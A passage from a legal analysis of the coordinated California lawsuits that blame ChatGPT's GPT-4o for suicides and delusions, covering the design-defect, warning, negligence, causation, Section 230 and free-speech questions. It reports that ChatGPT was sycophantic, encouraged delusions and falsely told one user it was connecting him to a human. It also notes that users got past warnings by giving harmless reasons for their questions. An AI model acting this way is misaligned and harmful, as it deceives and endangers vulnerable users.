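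To show that a safer design was feasible, the plaintiffs point out that ChatGPT already refuses to supply copyrighted books and song lyrics. The Raines made the same argument in their earlier suit, Bloomberg Government reported. They later added that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm two months before their son died, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). If they can prove that, they will have shown that a stricter design was possible, because OpenAI had already used one.

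The copyright comparison has weaknesses. When ChatGPT declines to reproduce a book, it refuses one request but doesn't end the conversation. Suicidal intent is also harder to recognise than a request for a song, because people discuss suicide in novels, in research and in grief. Most importantly, ending the conversation suddenly could leave someone in danger with nobody to talk to. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case for a design that stops the conversation and connects the person to a human. ChatGPT falsely told Shamblin it was doing roughly this.

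Automatically stopping conversations about self-harm would not have helped everyone. Brooks's chats were about mathematics, and the lawyers describe no conversation in which Ceccanti discussed suicide. A safer design would also have to detect a user's spiral into delusion. Adler suggested using the existing safety tools properly and nudging users in long sessions to start new ones.

### Warnings, negligence and unfair competition

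The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI should have warned users, even if the design was acceptable. Under strict liability, a maker must warn of dangers that were known or knowable when it distributed the product. Under negligence, it must give a warning if a reasonably careful company would have done so. Brooks's lawyers say OpenAI should have told users that they could become dependent on ChatGPT, that its safety features had limits, and that it was no substitute for other people.

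OpenAI admitted that its safeguards weaken in long chats only in late August 2025, after Lacey, Shamblin and Enneking had died. But it had published its account of the withdrawn update on 2 May, before their deaths and before Brooks and Irwin reached their worst point. From then on, it could hardly say that the mental health risks of sycophancy were unknown.

The plaintiffs must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Brooks was already suspicious enough to keep asking ChatGPT for reality checks, so OpenAI could argue that a notice on the screen would have added little. Brooks could answer that a fixed warning from the company would have been the one message ChatGPT couldn't persuade him to dismiss.

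The ordinary negligence claims are about OpenAI's conduct. The rushed launch matters most to these claims, since strict liability does not depend on how carefully the company tested its product. The lawyers say a reasonable company would have tested GPT-4o thoroughly, given it consistent safety rules, and built in hard stops for delusions and other crises.

California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Brooks's lawyers say OpenAI's practices were all three, because it marketed GPT-4o as safe while knowing that its safeguards failed, and it practised psychology without a licence. The licensing argument relies on a broad definition of psychotherapy, which includes using psychological methods to change a person's feelings and behaviour. The argument stretches a law written for human practitioners, and a judge may not accept it. Brooks's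 direct financial loss under the unfair competition claim is his subscription fee. The claim is valuable mainly because it lets a court order changes to the product.

### Criminal statutes in a civil case

Negligence per se lets a plaintiff use the breach of a statute as evidence of negligence. In California, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a law, the breach caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption.

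According to the petition filed in the Superior Court of California, the families in all four death cases rely on section 401(a) of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. Because ChatGPT cannot commit a crime, the families would have to connect its messages to a deliberate act by OpenAI or Altman. Fox has a further problem because the lawyers' summaries do not show ChatGPT encouraging her husband to end his life.

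Only the Shamblins also cite section 192(b), on involuntary manslaughter. That offence doesn't require an intent to kill, so they could rely on it without proving deliberate encouragement. But it does require much more serious carelessness than ordinary negligence.

The suits are civil cases, and only a prosecutor can bring criminal charges. If the families won, the court could order OpenAI to pay damages but could not convict or imprison anyone. News coverage blurred this distinction. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits "allege wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence", closely following the lawyers' own press release. Tech Justice Law's page *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* opens by claiming that OpenAI and Altman "committed manslaughter", and only later explains that the allegation supports a claim of negligence per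 se.

### What the plaintiffs want

The plaintiffs want damages and changes to ChatGPT. Brooks asks for compensation for his financial losses and his suffering, a refund of his subscription, and punitive damages. Punitive damages require proof of more than carelessness, and his lawyers allege that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety.

Brooks wants the court to order changes that would affect every user. OpenAI would have to reduce psychological dependency through design, display prominent warnings, and alert a user's emergency contact when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs. An independent monitor would audit the company every quarter, and OpenAI would have to publish its internal safety testing each year. Brooks also wants it to delete models and training data built from users' conversations without proper safeguards. He seeks an order against "false and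 misleading advice" as well, but it would be almost impossible to make any chatbot comply fully. Alerts to emergency contacts could also discourage people from speaking openly.

Brooks does not ask for ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically, although his lawyers call the lack of this feature a defect. Stephanie Gray does ask for it in a later case over the death of Austin Gray, and that case is now part of the same coordinated proceeding, Courthouse News reported. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, so a court order would have to cover later models to protect most current users.

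## How OpenAI answers, and what the two sides dispute

OpenAI has published very little about the seven suits. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, posted on 25 November 2025, it added only that it was reviewing "new legal filings". Three months later, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it asked the public to reserve judgment because the facts in such cases "are often not reflected in the initial filings". The fullest early statement of its defence is its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, also filed on 25 November.

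### The defence in the Raine case

OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. Its lawyers argue that he was already in danger. Insurance Journal (2025) reported from the filing that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. He also wrote that he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and they had ignored him. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times.

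OpenAI also blames the way he used ChatGPT. Its terms of use bar under-18s from using it without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. Users also agree that they rely on it at their "sole risk". According to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, OpenAI also says that other people failed to respond to his distress, and that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release.

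Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family says Adam got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions. They also say OpenAI instructed GPT-4o in its rulebook to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant, which would have made the safeguards easier to bypass.

Some parts of this defence would apply to the seven suits better than others. Lacey was also under 18 and, by his father's account, also gave a harmless reason for a dangerous question. But Brooks was discussing mathematics and Madden spirituality, and the terms allow both. The number of referrals helps OpenAI less against the Shamblins, because ChatGPT took so long to give their son a hotline number on his last night.

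California law also weakens the misuse argument, because misuse is a complete defence only if it was so unusual that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their chats, so it will struggle to call such use unforeseeable.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI also answers that it keeps making ChatGPT safer. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress. It also began testing a system that moves sensitive messages to a more careful model, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, which Willison (2025) reposted. In a document on child safety, OpenAI (2025) describes plans to estimate users' ages and give those under 18 a more protected version. In February 2026 the company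 said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify. The same month, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

The largest documented change is OpenAI's update on 3 October 2025 to GPT-5, then the default model. The company said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that poor responses had fallen by 65% to 80%. It also published its first estimates of how many users were in distress.

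| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Fall in poor responses in real use, against August's GPT-5 | Fall in poor responses as judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated test score, earlier GPT-5 to October's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

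OpenAI estimated the shares of users by searching real conversations for warning signs. Such conversations are rare, so a search broad enough to find most of them also flags some harmless ones. Some users appear in more than one row. The 0.07% estimated to show possible signs of psychosis or mania would be about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The figure does not measure how many of them were ill before they started using ChatGPT.

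The 65% to 80% fall is between two versions of GPT-5, so it does not measure improvement over GPT-4o, the model in the lawsuits. Psychiatrists and psychologists did compare the new model with GPT-4o. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The automated scores come from more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations in each area, so they do not indicate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. All these results depend on OpenAI's own definitions of a good response.

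In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk from one conversation into later ones. They cover self-harm and harm to others. They would apparently do little for a user in Brooks's position, with a grand theory and no thoughts of violence.

### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

Strict liability applies to products, but OpenAI's filings in the coordinated cases call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Some precedent supports OpenAI, since courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In *Jacobs v. Meta*, a California trial court dismissed a negligent-design claim in 2023 because it found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product".

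The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over design choices, and the Garcia case against Character.AI supports them. Judge Anne Conway treated the company's chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, called the decision "truly historic". But Conway was a federal judge in Florida ruling on whether the case could go forward. She later refused to allow an early appeal, and the case then settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

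In 2023, the federal judge overseeing social media cases in California looked at each challenged function separately and declined to decide whether a whole platform was a product. Under that approach, ChatGPT's memory feature would be fairly easy to isolate, since OpenAI can switch it on or off. Sycophancy would be harder to isolate because it exists only in the wording of ChatGPT's replies.

The state judge in California's coordinated social media cases held that the platforms were not products, but let negligence claims proceed. That makes a total victory for OpenAI on this question less likely than some commentary suggests. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would be "dispositive". Such a ruling would end the strict liability claims, and the plaintiffs would lose the rule that makes a manufacturer justify its design, but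 they could still argue that OpenAI was negligent or broke the Unfair Competition Law.

None of these trial-court decisions binds Judge Schulman. He could answer the question when he rules on a demurrer, or wait until the two sides have produced evidence about how ChatGPT works. A decision by the court of appeal would settle the question for the coordinated cases, unless the California Supreme Court reviewed that decision.

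### Did ChatGPT cause the harm?

In Raine, OpenAI argues that a person with a long history of suicidal thoughts may die by suicide whatever a chatbot writes. The argument has force because ChatGPT has so many users that some would become psychotic or suicidal in any given week even if the program had no effect on anyone. A death after heavy use is therefore not enough to prove that ChatGPT caused it.

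In December 2025, Fortune described the seven suits as claiming that ChatGPT harmed people "even when they had no prior mental health issues". That description fits Irwin and Brooks but not Shamblin or Enneking, who already had suicidal thoughts. Their families can still win if ChatGPT made matters worse, because a harm can have more than one substantial factor.

OpenAI can argue that the four people who died broke the chain of causation by taking their own lives. The families reply that suicide was the very danger OpenAI should have guarded against. A jury may also divide responsibility and reduce an award.

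Research so far offers little support for either side. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice for different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on the chatbot and less contact with other people. But the researchers did not assign how long each person used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. They also did not test whether ChatGPT causes delusions or suicide.

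OpenAI has the data for a more relevant study of whether delusional or suicidal conversations became more common during the few days of the sycophantic April 2025 update and less common after OpenAI withdrew it. That pattern would be good evidence that sycophancy contributes to such conversations. However, a few days may be too short to reveal an effect that builds up over weeks, as Brooks's delusion did.

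Such a study could not prove what happened to any one plaintiff. A jury would need the user's complete chat history, medical records and testimony from people who knew the user to decide that. Irwin, who has his psychiatrist's note, comes closest to having this evidence. Lacey's father may need OpenAI to recover his son's deleted chats.

OpenAI may also dispute whether some plaintiffs suffered the kind of injury that product liability law covers. Kerschner and colleagues point to *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court dismissed claims over gambling addiction because New York's product liability law requires physical injury. California courts don't have to follow that decision, but Madden, whose losses were mainly financial, is the plaintiff most vulnerable to a similar argument.

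### Did OpenAI know, and could it have built a safer model?

OpenAI says it thoroughly tested how GPT-4o handled mental health before releasing it. It can also argue that nobody had a reliable way to measure these dangers in May 2024. The worrying conversations are a tiny share of the total and hard to detect, and even clinicians often disagree about the best reply.

The plaintiffs can reply by citing OpenAI's October 2025 post, in which the company wrote that it was "adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies" to its standard safety tests for future models. It already tested for suicide and self-harm. So whatever testing GPT-4o passed, OpenAI's routine checks apparently did not cover the delusions and dependence that Irwin, Madden and Brooks describe.

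The same post is also evidence that a safer design was feasible. GPT-5's automated scores rose sharply within two months, most of all on psychosis and mania. The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o also showed an improvement, though a smaller one. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries in 2026, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. This suggests that at least one safeguard has very little downside for users, which would matter under the risk-benefit test.

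OpenAI can answer that a method available in October 2025 was not necessarily available that spring, let alone in May 2024. By October it had a newer model and had spent months working with more than 170 clinicians. The plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI could have done similar work earlier, perhaps by having clinicians review long conversations with GPT-4o before launch.

Whether a jury hears about the October update may depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. California's Evidence Code does not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, the California Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs could present the update as proof that a better design was possible.

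Some commentators doubt that design-defect law fits language models. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot explain precisely why a model produces one word rather than another. But the plaintiffs object to deliberate choices by OpenAI's staff, such as what to reward in training and when to interrupt a conversation, so they do not need an explanation for each word.

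OpenAI's internal records would do most to settle this dispute. They should show which mental health tests GPT-4o passed, what staff reported about distressed users after its release, and which safeguards the company considered and rejected. If they include a warning about such users dated before June 2025, when the earliest death with a published date occurred, it would damage OpenAI badly.

### Do free speech or Section 230 block the claims?

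OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defence in Raine. The statute shields online services from liability for information provided by others, so a person generally cannot sue a social network over another user's post. But ChatGPT writes its own replies, and the statute treats anyone even partly responsible for creating content as a provider of that content. OpenAI's best argument is probably that the replies derive from text other people wrote and the user's prompts.

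Most of the published commentary is sceptical. National Law Review calls the defence "highly unlikely" to succeed, and the Daily Journal reported without qualification that it does not apply to AI companies in wrongful-death cases. That is too strong, because the appeal courts have not settled the question, but the plaintiffs do seem to have the better argument. They can also point to the social media cases, where the state judge found that Section 230 did not bar several claims about the platforms' own conduct.

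So far, the First Amendment defence is mostly a prediction by commentators. Press accounts of OpenAI's answer in Raine do not mention it, but Character.AI used it in the Garcia case. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in teaching slides from George Mason University (2026), Character.AI compared the suit to failed ones over music, films and video games, and argued that a ruling against it would restrict the public's right to receive speech.

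Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reported. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that runs ChatGPT.) She was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output protected speech at that stage. Tech Justice Law went further than she did when it summarized the ruling as saying that the First Amendment "does not apply here". Another company could offer a better explanation. OpenAI, for example, might argue that its staff express a view about good answers when they train a model, much as an editor does.

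Even if a court accepted that ChatGPT's output is speech, some claims would probably survive. Kerschner and colleagues note that courts have declined to treat the First Amendment as a complete bar to failure-to-warn claims. A warning that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations would not restrict what the program writes. Brooks's request for an order against "false and misleading advice" is much more vulnerable to a First Amendment defense, because a judge would have to control the content of the replies.

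The Section 230 and First Amendment defences mainly raise questions of law, so Schulman could rule on them before the two sides exchange most of their evidence. Both involve federal law, so either question could eventually reach the US Supreme Court.
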